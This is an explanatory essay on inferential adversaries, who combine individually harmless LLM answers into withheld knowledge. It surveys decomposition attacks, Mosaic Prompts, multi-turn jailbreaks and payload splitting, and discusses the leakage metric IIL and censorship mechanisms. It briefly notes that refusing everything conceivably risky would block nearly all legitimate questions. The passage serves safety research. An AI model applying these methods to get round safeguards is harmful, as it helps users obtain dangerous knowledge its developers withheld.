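# Inferential adversaries: how harmless-looking AI answers can be combined into harmful knowledge

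## How harmless answers can add up to a harmful one

An inferential adversary is a person who uses an AI system to learn something its developer wants to withhold, by asking only questions the system is allowed to answer. No single reply contains the forbidden information, but the user can infer it by combining several replies. The term comes from research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Officials who handle state secrets and statisticians who publish data about people have dealt with versions of the same problem for decades.

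### Refusals, filters and jailbreaks

Developers of capable models rely mainly on two layers of protection. The first is refusal training, which is further training that teaches a model to decline requests whose answers could help somebody do harm. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, point out that the most capable systems get this training, while weaker models that anyone can download often have lighter refusal training, which a user can remove with a little extra training. The second layer is filters, which are separate programs. An input filter checks the request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. A guarded model is a capable model with refusal training and perhaps filters.

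A jailbreak is an attempt to get past these layers by wording or disguising a request so that the model produces text it should have refused. Researchers commonly score jailbreaks by the share of attempts that produce such text.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a filter as a function $f$ on strings, where a string is any piece of text. The provider chooses a set $P$ of permitted strings, which can be defined by meaning (no instructions for illegal acts) or by form (no words from a given list). If $x$ is in $P$, then $f(x) = x$ and the text passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter returns some permitted string instead, such as "I am unable to answer". This kind of filter is stateless, meaning that it checks each request or answer without any history.

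Filters are built this way for practical reasons. A user can start a new conversation at any time, and the text of the old one usually does not carry over. Approving combinations of answers in advance, rather than single answers, quickly becomes unmanageable, because a thousand possible answers make about 166 million sets of three. Stateful monitors, which are checks that do carry history, face a further difficulty because most of the questions at issue are dual-use, meaning that both ordinary and malicious users have reason to ask them. A filter that receives only the question cannot determine who is asking or why.

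### Four cities

Suppose a company will open an office in Lyon, Porto, Graz or Turku, and has instructed its public assistant, a language-model chatbot, not to reveal which city. The assistant also answers questions from job-seekers about job adverts, from contractors about building permits, and from travellers about the flight routes on which the company has arranged fares for its staff. A user who starts with no information gives each city a one in four chance.

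The user asks about job adverts and learns that the company is hiring in Lyon, Porto and Graz. This rules out Turku and raises the chance of each remaining city to one in three. The user then asks about building permits and learns of applications in Porto, Graz and Turku, which rules out Lyon and leaves Porto and Graz. The staff fares cover Lyon, Porto and Turku, which rules out Graz, so the office will open in Porto.

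Each of the three replies, taken alone, leaves three possible cities. An output filter that blocks any reply identifying the new site would correctly pass all three, because none of them identifies it. The order of the questions makes no difference. The user could ask them on separate days, or have three friends ask one each, and then rule out cities on paper. Combining answers outside the service, where the provider cannot see it, is called pooling.

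Real answers are usually less conclusive than this. A building permit might be for a warehouse, so the user would be fairly confident of Porto rather than certain, which may well be enough for their purposes. The user must also already know that a firm about to open an office needs staff, premises and a way to get there.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a close relative of this example, which it calls inadvertent context leakage. The secret is part of the context, meaning the text that the assistant has in front of it while it works. The adversary wants the value of a predicate, a yes-or-no property of that context such as "the city is Porto". They send a fixed number of ordinary messages and infer the value from the replies, so they only need to be able to exchange messages with the assistant. In the cases that most concern developers, the model instead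 learned the dangerous knowledge, about weapons for example, in training, and that knowledge is mixed up with ordinary science that students and engineers ask about every day.

### The adversary who needs no forbidden output

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attacker by their goals. A security adversary wants one forbidden output. Each request $q$ has a set $T_q$ of impermissible replies, and the attacker scores 1 if the reply $a$ is in that set and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if the score is 0 for every possible request and reply. Jailbreaks fit this description, as does prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a model processes. Anyone who knows $T_q$ can tell whether an attack succeeded by reading the reply.

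An inferential adversary succeeds to the degree that the replies strengthen their belief in the forbidden answer. They aren't trying to get the model to produce a particular text. Glukhov and colleagues measure this success as impermissible information leakage, which is the attacker's gain in belief weighted by their final belief.

A model that resists every jailbreak may still leak information. Suppose the company's engineers have put every sentence that identifies Porto as the site in the forbidden set, and no question, however it is worded, can make the assistant produce one. The assistant is then secure in the sense just defined. The user with the three lists still learns that the site is Porto, because none of the lists was in the forbidden set.

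The company could also forbid answers about building permits, but contractors with a legitimate interest would then have to go elsewhere. Even with this ban, the job adverts and staff fares together rule out Turku and Graz, so the probability the user assigns to Porto still doubles, from one in four to one in two. Stopping the leak altogether means refusing more of the questions that the assistant exists to answer. The company could also judge whole conversations instead of single replies, but this helps only if the user asks everything in one conversation and doesn't split the questions across three.

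Permitted answers are dangerous only to the extent that they supply something the user lacked and could not easily get elsewhere. For example, Glukhov and colleagues (2023) observe that every forbidden text consists of letters, which a model can hardly refuse to output. But the user would need to know the text already to put the letters in the right order, so the model has told them nothing new.

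Multi-turn jailbreaks also involve several innocent-looking messages. The user starts with harmless requests and gradually escalates, using the model's earlier replies to make it more likely to answer later requests. With the company's assistant, this would be a long chat about expansion plans that ends with the assistant naming Porto. That final reply is a forbidden output, and Glukhov and colleagues argue that an output filter could block it without any memory of the chat. They make the same point about payload splitting, where the user gives the model a forbidden request in fragments to reassemble. Their inferential attacker instead uses separate conversations, so earlier replies don't influence later ones, and none of the replies has to be one that a filter should block.

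### Secrets made of unclassified parts

Governments have faced this problem with paper documents. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist (1991), a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a United States nuclear site, considered whether a collection of unclassified items can itself be classified. He reported that experts disagreed, but his own answer was no, at least where the compiler adds nothing of substance. He relied on what he called the keystone principle, which holds that when a classified fact is divided into parts, at least one part should stay classified. If unclassified items together reveal a secret, someone made a mistake earlier. Classifying the compilation does not correct that mistake, because an adversary can gather the same items and combine them independently.

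Quist traced the rule to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme after the war. In a 1958 bulletin, the Commission wrote that "a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified." A 1959 bulletin addressed production and shipping records, which might each show an amount too small to matter but together reveal a significant total. The Commission's remedy was to classify enough of the individual records that nobody could work out the total from the rest. These bulletins were inconsistent with a 1950 letter, in which the Commission had told a contractor to give top-secret protection to whole files of lower-grade documents if someone could combine them to estimate a top-secret figure.

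Federal rules now let officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items, a practice Quist opposed. Under section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), the items together must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration kept the order in force, according to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*.

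The courts had by then accepted similar reasoning. In a 1982 case, which the Justice Department summarised in FOIA Update's *Significant New Decisions*, the Army refused to release ratings of its major combat units, arguing that together they could give insight into overall military capability. A district court ordered disclosure, but the appeals court reversed the order and held that the government could withhold a sensitive compilation even if its parts were not necessarily classified. The same year, William Webster, then director of the FBI, published an article about a test called "Operation Mosaic". According to the opinion in FindLaw's *Ryan Noah Shapiro, Appellant v. United States Department of Justice, Appellee*, he described how a requester could expose sensitive sources by combining innocuous-looking released records with other releases or with personal knowledge.

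Lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) calls it uncontroversial as a statement of fact, since insignificant pieces of information can become significant in combination. In national security disputes, though, parties usually use it to argue for withholding information, and it could justify withholding nearly anything because almost any fact might combine with some other fact. Similarly, an AI provider that refused every question that could conceivably contribute to a harmful inference could end up refusing nearly everything.

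As part of his main argument, Quist reasoned that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage, so releasing any number of them also does zero damage. He conceded in a footnote that the total might be different if officials weighed risks against benefits item by item. The risks of several releases can be independent and add up in full, while some of the benefits are duplicates that officials should count only once. Each release might then look worthwhile when the whole set is not. An AI filter that approves questions one at a time can make the same error.

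### From databases to differential privacy

In computing, the problem arose early with statistical databases. A payroll system might refuse to display individual salaries but give totals for groups. A user could then ask for the total for a ten-person department, ask for the same total without the manager, and subtract to find the manager's salary. Both totals cover enough people to look safe. Methods for preventing this are called inference control. They include refusing queries about very small groups, limiting the overlap between successive queries, and adding random error to the results.

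Privacy researchers went through a similar change of approach, which Glukhov and colleagues use as a model for AI safety. Early attempts to protect personal data removed names and other identifiers, or made the people in a dataset resemble one another, on the assumption that nobody could then pick out an individual. Attackers could combine the cleaned dataset with other data and do so anyway. Researchers call this a composition attack. Differential privacy takes a different starting point. Instead of asking whether a given release looks anonymous, it limits how much any one person's data can affect what the public sees, and it does this by adding a controlled amount of noise to the data or to the answers. (The chronology is a little less neat than the story. The paper that Glukhov and colleagues cite for differential privacy dates from 2006, and the two attacks they cite against the older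 methods date from 2008.)

Deleting names from a dataset and blocking forbidden sentences from a chatbot both handle items one at a time, so an attacker can defeat them by combining items. But a statistical office has a definite list of people to protect, whereas the provider of a general-purpose model has to specify which knowledge is dangerous and guess what the attacker already knows. Noise is also easier to tolerate in a national average than in a reply to a factual question, where it means a wrong answer or none.

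### The idea reaches language models

In their 2023 paper on censorship, Glukhov and colleagues applied these concerns to chatbots. They defined "censorship" as any method by which a provider regulates a model's inputs or outputs, and they gave three arguments that filters cannot guarantee safety.

The first argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation which says that no general procedure can determine from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter that must catch every program with a certain forbidden behaviour would therefore have to solve an undecidable problem. The paper includes the caveat that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, though checking what programs do is hard in practice too. The second argument concerns encoding. If the user can instruct the model to scramble its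 replies and knows how to unscramble them, any innocent-looking reply might be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that accounts for this possibility must block everything or nothing.

Both of these arguments are about forbidden text in disguise, so they belong with the security adversary. The third led directly to the idea of the inferential adversary. Glukhov and colleagues called the attack "Mosaic Prompts" and wrote a forbidden text $w$ as $w = S(\{e_1, \ldots, e_n\})$, where the $e_i$ are permitted parts and $S$ is the structure that joins them. The user obtains each part in a separate conversation, so the filter never has the other parts or the structure. In the example of the four cities, the parts are the three lists, and the structure is the instruction to keep the city that appears on all of them. In the extreme case, if a model follows instructions well enough and may give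 just two different replies, a user could in principle extract any text one bit at a time. Two of these one-bit replies would be enough to single out one city in four. The input checks would have to be lax for this to work, and the user must already know $S$, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge is often a strong assumption. They also note that Isaac Asimov had described a similar loophole in fiction, where several robots each perform a seemingly innocent act and together poison a person. They recommend treating the matter as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users to reduce a risk that no filter can eliminate.

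A year later, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "inferential adversary" and an automated form of the attack, the decomposition attack. This was the first version of a paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR published in 2025. In a decomposition attack, the attacker uses a weaker model of their own to split a refused task into permitted requests and combine the answers. The 2023 paper emphasized an attacker who rebuilds a forbidden text from permitted ones, whereas this paper emphasizes an attacker who becomes better informed, even if no forbidden text ever exists.

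Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt studied the same problem at about the same time but set it up differently. In their threat model, the attacker can use several models. At each turn, the attacker reviews the record so far and chooses a model and a prompt. The attacker wins if any output meets a fixed condition, such as being a working program of a forbidden kind. The guarded model does the difficult, harmless parts, and a weaker helper model that refuses nothing does the easy, forbidden parts, so the guarded model never produces the forbidden output itself. Jones and colleagues found that such pairs succeeded far more often than either model alone, and they concluded that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm. Researchers are still extending this work, for example to requests spread over separate sessions in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026).

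The helper model extends the reach of the threat. In the 2023 account, a single filtered model had to supply all the parts, so every part had to be permissible. When an attacker has a helper, only the parts the helper cannot manage have to be permissible, and there are fewer of those as freely available models improve.

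## Theory: measuring what an attacker learns

How much an attacker learns from a guarded model depends partly on what they and their helper model could have worked out without it. Glukhov and colleagues account for this by scoring an inferential adversary on their beliefs before and after the attack.

### The formal model

The attacker wants the answer to a question, $q$, but does not send it because the guarded model would refuse to answer. For the company with the secret office site, $q$ is "Which city will it be?" The set $A_q$ contains every answer that would count as forbidden knowledge when paired with $q$. In this example, its only member is Porto. If $q$ were a request for a forbidden computer program, $A_q$ would contain every text that includes a working version of the program.

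Before the attack, the attacker gives each possible answer $a$ to a question $q$ a probability $p(a \mid q)$, where the bar means "given". The attacker then sends the guarded model $k$ permitted questions and records each question with its reply. Glukhov and colleagues call this record the knowledge pile and write it as $h_k = \{(q_1, a_1), \ldots, (q_k, a_k)\}$. After reading it, the attacker updates the probability to $p(a \mid h_k, q)$. In the paper's experiments, a helper model plays the attacker, and the attacker's beliefs are the probabilities this model assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question.

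$A_q$ differs from $T_q$, the set of forbidden replies that decides whether a security adversary scores 1 or 0. The members of $A_q$ are conclusions the attacker might reach, and the guarded model need never print them. What counts is how strongly the attacker believes them, so an inferential adversary's score is a matter of degree:

$$s(q, h_k) = \sum_{a \in A_q} p(a \mid h_k, q)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid h_k, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

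The definition does not specify how the attacker gets from the old belief to the new one. An ideal reasoner would use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the belief in each answer by how likely the replies would be if that answer were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the example of the user with three lists, Lyon, Graz and Turku are each missing from one list, and Porto is missing from none. Suppose the user treats the lists as imperfect evidence, and a list is 27 times less likely to omit a city if the office is going there than if it is going elsewhere. Each of the three omitted cities then ends up with 1/27 of Porto's weight, so the user's belief in Porto is $1/(1 + 3/27)$, or 0.90.

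An attacker needs some idea of those likelihoods, and may be able to get it by practising. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* describes a game in which the adversary first queries a public model to learn how its replies vary with the hidden fact, then chooses a victim. Only the provider sees the practice queries. Since the adversary in this game only has to guess yes or no, a user who is 51 per cent sure of Porto would make the same guess as one who is 90 per cent sure. The score that Glukhov and colleagues use would differ between these two users.

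### Impermissible information leakage

When there is only one forbidden answer, the sum has a single term, which Glukhov and colleagues call impermissible information leakage (IIL):

$$\text{IIL} = p(\text{after}) \times \ln\frac{p(\text{after})}{p(\text{before})}$$

Both probabilities are the attacker's belief in the forbidden answer. The fraction is the factor by which that belief has grown, and its logarithm is zero if the belief has not changed. The multiplier in front is a weight that is close to one if the attacker ends up nearly certain of the answer and close to zero if they still think it unlikely.

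With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. A log ratio of one nat means that a belief has been multiplied by $e$, about 2.718, just as one bit means that it has doubled. (Glukhov and colleagues do not specify the base of the logarithm for IIL, but it affects only the unit.) The user who began with four equally likely cities and is now 90 per cent sure of Porto has a log ratio of $\ln 3.6$, or 1.28 nats, and an IIL of $0.90 \times 1.28$, or about 1.15 nats. Conclusive lists would have raised the belief to 1 and the IIL to $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, the most that anyone starting from one in four can gain.

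Glukhov and colleagues first considered two simpler measures. One was the change in accuracy, meaning how often the attacker's best guess is right. This misses changes in confidence. If a user's belief in Porto rises from 0.30 to 0.90, Porto may have been the best guess all along, and accuracy would not change. The other was the log ratio alone, which information theorists call pointwise mutual information. It captures changes in confidence but treats a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, because both are ninefold. Yet only after the second rise does the attacker consider the right answer likely. Weighting the log ratio by the final belief makes the second rise count a hundred times as much as the first.

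| Belief before | Belief after | Log ratio | IIL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.09 | −1.02 | −0.09 |

Because of the weight, IIL does not add up across conversations, and summing it conversation by conversation understates the leak. Suppose one conversation raises the user's probability from 0.25 to 0.50 and a second raises it from 0.50 to 0.90. Scored separately, the conversations leak 0.35 and 0.53 nats, a total of 0.88. Scored as one conversation, the same change leaks 1.15 nats.

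The log ratio without the weight does add up. In *Belief in Information Flow* (2005), Clarkson, Myers and Schneider proposed measuring leaks from computer programs by how much the accuracy of the attacker's belief improves. When there is one true secret, their measure is the log ratio, and they proved that the total over a series of interactions equals the sum of the steps. A negative value means that the attacker's belief has moved away from the truth, which they called misinformation.

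IIL is a poor guide to how badly a defence has misled an attacker. A user whose belief in Porto falls from 0.25 to about 0.09 scores −0.09, the lowest score possible from that starting point. If the belief falls further, the score rises back towards zero, so a user who has wrongly ruled Porto out scores the same as one who has learned nothing. A provider has little reason to worry about either of them.

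### Averages, and why not mutual information

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same questions can produce different records. Someone assessing a model before release has to consider all the records it might produce. Glukhov and colleagues therefore define expected IIL, which averages the score over the possible records:

$$\text{expected IIL} = \sum_{h} P(h) \sum_{a \in A_q} p(a \mid h, q)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid h, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

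$P(h)$ is the probability that the attacker's questions produce record $h$ after any filter has acted on the replies. If the assistant gives useful lists half the time, which leak 1.15 nats, and vague replies the other half, which leak nothing, expected IIL is 0.58 nats. Glukhov and colleagues want defences to keep expected IIL below a set limit.

Expected IIL is an average, so a low value can include rare but serious leaks. An assistant that makes the user certain of Porto in one run out of a hundred, and otherwise leaks nothing, has an expected IIL of 0.014 nats. So does an assistant that always raises the user's belief in Porto from 0.25 to a little over 0.26. The company would presumably much prefer the second.

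Mutual information, a standard tool from information theory, can measure what an attacker learns. It is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *A False Sense of Safety* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the paper, introduces it through the game of Twenty Questions. If a player has to find a number from 1 to 100, "Is it between 1 and 50?" is a better question than "Is it between 1 and 10?", because the answer to the second question will be "no" nine times out of ten, and a "no" rules out only ten numbers. The first question yields 0.69 nats of information on average and the second 0.33.

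The formula for mutual information is the one above, except that the inner sum covers every possible answer, not just the forbidden ones. It therefore doesn't distinguish between good and bad outcomes for the provider. Suppose misleading job adverts leave the user completely certain that the office will open in Graz. Summing over all four cities gives $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, the same as if the user had become certain of Porto. Summing over $A_q$ alone gives zero. A developer who promised to keep mutual information low would have broken the promise, although the secret is safe. Glukhov and colleagues consider it acceptable for an attacker to become sure of a wrong or permitted answer. That is reasonable when secrecy is the only concern, but less clearly right for physical hazards, where a person acting on confident but wrong instructions can still cause an accident.

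Mutual information is the natural choice for other purposes, such as estimating how many queries an attack needs. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) derives this number from how much each reply reveals about a target property. In its experiments on seven models, attackers who received only the text of the answers needed about a thousand queries. They needed about a hundred if they also received the model's numerical scores for possible next words, and a few dozen if they received its full reasoning. IIL doesn't measure this effort, because it depends only on the attacker's beliefs before and after the attack. One of the paper's target properties is whether a model will comply with or refuse a harmful instruction, so a jailbreak can be analysed as inference too. The line between inferential adversaries and jailbreakers thus depends on what the attacker wants to obtain, and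 information theory can describe both.

The 2024 draft proves in an appendix that expected IIL keeps three useful properties of mutual information. It is never negative, even though the score of a single run can be. It also obeys a chain rule, so on average the leak from two replies together equals the leak from the first plus the further leak from the second. Finally, an attacker cannot increase the leak by processing the replies afterwards.

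These proofs treat the attacker's beliefs and the guarded model's replies as parts of one consistent probability distribution, which means the attacker understands how the replies relate to the truth. If a developer has set up an assistant to mislead a user who trusts it, that user lacks this understanding, and their expected IIL can be negative. The theory also assumes that the attacker has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know, and helper models fall well short of that.

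### What the attacker already knew

IIL can only be calculated for a model together with an attacker's starting beliefs. The same replies that leak 1.15 nats to a stranger leak about 0.11 to an estate agent who was already 80 per cent sure of Porto and ends up 90 per cent sure. This is deliberate, since Glukhov and colleagues want to measure marginal risk, the part of the danger that the guarded model adds. But a better helper model starts closer to the right answer, so as helpers improve, the measured leak can shrink even though the attacker finishes better informed.

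An alternative is to limit the attacker's final belief, regardless of how much it rose. The slides *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* propose such a rule for a system that answers queries about private data, using a person's age as the example secret. The system rejects a query if answering would leave the attacker with a belief above 0.15 in the true value. Because a rejection can itself reveal information about the secret, the slides propose applying the test to every possible value, not just the true one. A cap of 0.15 would stop the estate agent, who gains little, but permit a rise from 0.01 to 0.14, which has an IIL of 0.37, more than three times the estate agent's. Which rule is better depends on whether the provider wants to measure how much its users know or how much they learned from its answers.

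The usual measure of uncertainty can also mislead when an attacker starts with a mistaken belief. Clarkson and colleagues discuss a password that is A, B or C. A usually reliable source has told an attacker that it is A, so the attacker gives A a probability of 0.98 and B and C 0.01 each. The password is really C. The attacker tries A, fails, and now considers B and C equally likely. Their uncertainty has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, which would suggest that nothing leaked. Yet they are closer to the truth, because the probability they give C has risen fiftyfold, a log ratio of 5.64 bits.

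Under Clarkson and colleagues' measure, a program can leak more than five bits about a secret that has three possible values and needs only about 1.6 bits of storage. They explain that the attacker's belief was so wrong that correcting it took a large amount of information. *Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric* (2012) calls this result sound but puzzling and asks where the extra information could have come from. In the same year, *A Precise Information Flow Measure from Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) proposed a belief-based measure whose values, positive or negative, cannot exceed the size of the secret in magnitude. IIL has no such limit. The failed password guess has an IIL of 1.96 nats, or 2.8 bits, which is also more than the secret contains. An evaluator who starts with a badly misinformed helper model could therefore report a large leak from a reply that only ruled out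 one wrong answer. If the attacker gives the truth a probability of zero, the ratio becomes infinite, and Clarkson and colleagues exclude such beliefs by assumption.

Even a reasonable starting belief can be hard to measure. In experiments for the 2024 draft, a helper model called Mistral answered 20 of 30 forbidden questions when asked directly, but all 30 when it split them up and put the parts to a second copy of itself. The copy had no extra knowledge, so the gain must have come from better use of what the helper already knew, or from avoiding its own refusals. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to set a baseline and to separate the risk a deployed model adds from the strength of the attacker. In terms of the formula, $p(\text{before})$ was too low, and some of the apparent leak came from the helper's extra reasoning. A fairer baseline would give the helper the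 same number of steps without access to the guarded model.

They also concede that scores for different helper models are hard to compare, because the models start from different probabilities. In the published experiments, they leave out questions that the helper was already nearly certain about, partly to remove outliers. This is sensible, but it means that an average IIL describes only the questions on which the helper started out less certain.

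### Who lists the forbidden answers

To use the formula, someone has to specify the question $q$ and the set $A_q$. This is easy for a company with one secret, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to anticipate which questions malicious users care about. The formula doesn't measure a leak that corresponds to none of the questions the developer listed. Similarly, if the company protects only the name of the city, the formula counts zero nats of leakage when a user works out how many people will be employed there.

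The score also depends on how detailed the list of possible answers is. Suppose there are two possible buildings in each city, all equally likely at first, and the company forbids users to learn which one it has chosen. A user who becomes 90 per cent sure of one building in Porto scores $0.90 \times \ln 7.2$, or 1.78 nats, but would have scored 1.15 if the list contained only cities. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so two evaluators can report different leaks from the same conversation unless they agree on the list beforehand.

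For open-ended questions, $A_q$ may contain too many texts to calculate a helper model's probability for each one, and many of them mean the same thing. The 2024 draft says mutual information is hard to estimate for language models and suggests building on methods that group replies by meaning. The published paper avoids the problem by using multiple-choice questions, where $A_q$ is the correct option. This makes IIL easy to calculate, but it gives the attacker a list of candidate answers, which a real attacker might not have.

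In their draft, Glukhov and colleagues accept that benchmarks should specify concretely which knowledge or conclusions are harmful, and then test whether an attacker can reach them or something equivalent in meaning. They want assumptions about the attacker's background specified with the same care. The usual tests, which check whether a model refuses alarming requests, do neither. The objection therefore applies to existing tests at least as much as to IIL, which does force evaluators to state their assumptions.

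### Belief and the ability to do harm

IIL measures what an attacker learns, not whether they can use it. A person may learn how a watch works and still lack the tools, practice or patience to repair one. IIL also gives equal scores to equal gains in belief, whether the answer would reveal a surprise party or help somebody build a weapon, unless an evaluator judges severity separately.

The paper's test questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that researchers use as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The paper states that experts in these fields did not consider the questions and answers explicitly dangerous. Glukhov and colleagues selected the questions that automatic filters flagged as unsafe, so "impermissible" in the experiments means that a filter would have blocked the question. A high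 IIL on this set is therefore evidence that an attacker can get around a filter's judgement, but much weaker evidence that the attacker could hurt anyone.

Other work on information leaks includes the attacker's goals in the measure. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) uses a gain function $g(w, x)$, which is the value to the adversary of taking action $w$ when the secret is $x$. The adversary takes the action with the highest average value. For example, a rival firm might want to rent the office next door but be able to afford a lease in only one city. The lists raise its chance of success from 0.25 to 0.90. A reporter with time to visit two cities starts with a 0.50 chance of finding the site, and the lists raise it to 0.93. The IIL is 1.15 nats in both cases, but the firm's chance of success rises by 0.65 and the reporter's by only 0.43.

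The 2025 paper also separates the belief that guides the adversary's choice from the baseline used to judge its expected outcome. In expectation, a choice guided by a mistaken belief can do no better than one guided by the baseline. This handles misinformed attackers more directly than IIL does. But an evaluator would need to specify the attacker's possible actions and what each is worth to the attacker. For misuse of a general-purpose model, that is harder than listing forbidden answers.

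Glukhov and colleagues give a more modest reply in the 2024 draft. They write that once an evaluation has revealed a leak, the provider can assess how much its model contributed to the attacker's goal, or whether the attacker needed the model at all, and use that to decide whether to act. On this view, IIL is a screening test, and someone still has to establish what a person could do with the answer and whether a textbook would have been as useful.

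## Theory: limiting leakage and the cost to ordinary users

IIL is the attacker's gain in belief weighted by their final belief. A provider that accepts this as a measure of risk can try to keep it below a ceiling. Glukhov and colleagues call this information censorship, and the idea comes from differential privacy.

The corresponding guarantee against a security adversary, in the 2024 draft by Glukhov and colleagues, is a zero probability of forbidden outputs. A good enough output filter could provide that without affecting other users. Zero leakage is much more demanding, because every reply would have to be exactly as likely whether the office is going to Porto or elsewhere. The company's assistant then couldn't give any job adverts that depended on where the jobs were. Information censorship therefore permits a small positive amount of leakage, written $\varepsilon$.

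### A ceiling on leakage

A censorship mechanism is anything that changes the model's replies before the user gets them. It may block them, rewrite them or replace them at random. For a forbidden question $q$, a mechanism is a $(k, \varepsilon)$-information censorship mechanism if

$$\sup_{p \in \Phi;\; q_1, \ldots, q_k} \text{expected IIL}(p;\, q_1, \ldots, q_k) \le \varepsilon$$

$\Phi$ is the set of starting beliefs that the provider wants to guard against, and "sup" means the largest value over all those beliefs and all possible sets of $k$ questions. The provider must therefore keep the expected leak at or below $\varepsilon$ even when the attacker with the most to gain asks the $k$ most revealing questions. This guarantee limits only the average leak over the possible replies.

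The company's assistant leaks 1.39 nats across its three lists, so with $k = 3$ it fails this test for any ceiling below that. It looks much safer with $k = 1$, because a single list raises the belief only from one in four to one in three and leaks 0.096 nats.

Providers would find a ceiling on the leak from each reply far easier to check than a ceiling on the joint leak, because there are too many combinations of questions to test them all. In their 2024 draft, Glukhov and colleagues note that the simplest way to limit the joint leak would be to adjust each reply to what the user has already learned. They consider this unrealistic for public chatbots, because people can use separate conversations, accounts and models. They therefore looked for a way to derive a ceiling on the joint leak from a ceiling on each reply.

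### Adding up separate replies

Their composition theorem concerns a mechanism that keeps every single reply to at most $\varepsilon$ and has no access to earlier conversations. With $C$ for the answer to the forbidden question and $r_j$ for the $j$th reply, the theorem is

$$\text{total leak} \le k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} I_{A_q}(r_j;\, r_1, \ldots, r_{j-1} \mid C)$$

The sum on the right measures dependence between replies. It is the amount that earlier replies reveal about each new one when $C$ is already known, counting only the forbidden values of $C$.

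A small example shows why the theorem needs this sum. Suppose only Porto and Graz are possible, and a planner tosses a coin to decide whether the chosen site comes first or second in a memo. One permitted reply gives the order of the cities in the memo, and another gives the position of the chosen site. Each reply alone leaves the two cities equally likely, but together they reveal the site, leaking $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The $k\varepsilon$ part of the bound can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the dependence between the replies accounts for the whole leak.

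The sum is zero if the replies are independent of one another given $C$, or if $C$ determines them completely. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this could happen when there is a single true value, the model knows it, and every reply follows from it by a fixed rule. The total leak would then be at most $k\varepsilon$.

The three lists are a counterexample to that last claim. A fixed rule determines each list from the true city (the job adverts, for instance, omit Turku unless the office is going there), so the sum is zero. The limit should then be three times 0.096, or 0.29 nats, but the lists together leak 1.39. These figures assume that the site is Porto, whereas the proof averages over all the cities that the user considers possible. Averaging gives a total leak of 0.35 nats, still above the supposed limit of 0.22.

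The last step of the proof wrongly replaces a sum over forbidden answers with a sum over all answers. The full sum is a mutual information, which cannot be negative, but the sum over forbidden answers can be. The theorem does hold if the provider caps ordinary mutual information for each reply. One list carries 0.56 nats on that measure, so the bound for three lists is 1.69, above the true total of 1.39. But the provider would then have to treat a user's growing confidence in permitted answers as a leak, which IIL was designed to avoid.

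Another repair is to put into $\Phi$ every belief that an attacker might reach partway through an attack. A user who has read two lists and is undecided between Porto and Graz would then count as a possible attacker from the start. The ceiling for a single reply would have to cover the third list's effect on that user, which is much larger than its effect on someone who hasn't read the first two.

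### Randomised response

Glukhov and colleagues also propose a mechanism that keeps single replies within the limit. They adapted it from randomised response, a technique for surveys on sensitive subjects. Respondents use a random method, such as a coin toss, to decide whether to answer truthfully, so no single answer proves anything about the person who gave it. Because the researcher knows the odds, they can still estimate the total.

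In a simple version for the four cities, the assistant answers "Which city?" by naming the true city with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2. A user who initially thinks the four cities equally likely then assigns probability 0.4 to the named city and 0.2 to each of the others. If the site is Porto, the user's belief in Porto rises to 0.4 in 40 per cent of cases, which leaks 0.188 nats, and falls to 0.2 in the rest, which counts as −0.045 nats. The expected leak is $0.4 \times 0.188 - 0.6 \times 0.045$, or about 0.048 nats. Two independent replies leak about 0.096 nats.

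An ordinary user who asks the same question gets the correct answer 40 per cent of the time. This is better than guessing, but a job-seeker who relies on the answer will prepare to move to the wrong city more often than not.

The protection also weakens as the user repeats the question. The assistant is twice as likely to name a city if it is the true one, so each mention of a city doubles its weight in the user's estimate. Suppose a user asks 25 times and gets the average mix of replies, with ten mentions of Porto and five of each other city. Porto then has a weight of $2^{10}$ against $2^5$ for each of the others, and the user is 91 per cent sure of it. A survey researcher is supposed to average out the noise across thousands of respondents, but here an attacker can average out the noise to find the true city.

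The mechanism that Glukhov and colleagues define withholds answers instead of giving false ones. It passes on the model's own reply with probability $t$ and otherwise returns a harmless string, such as an empty reply. The value of $t$ is

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L},\, 1\right)$$

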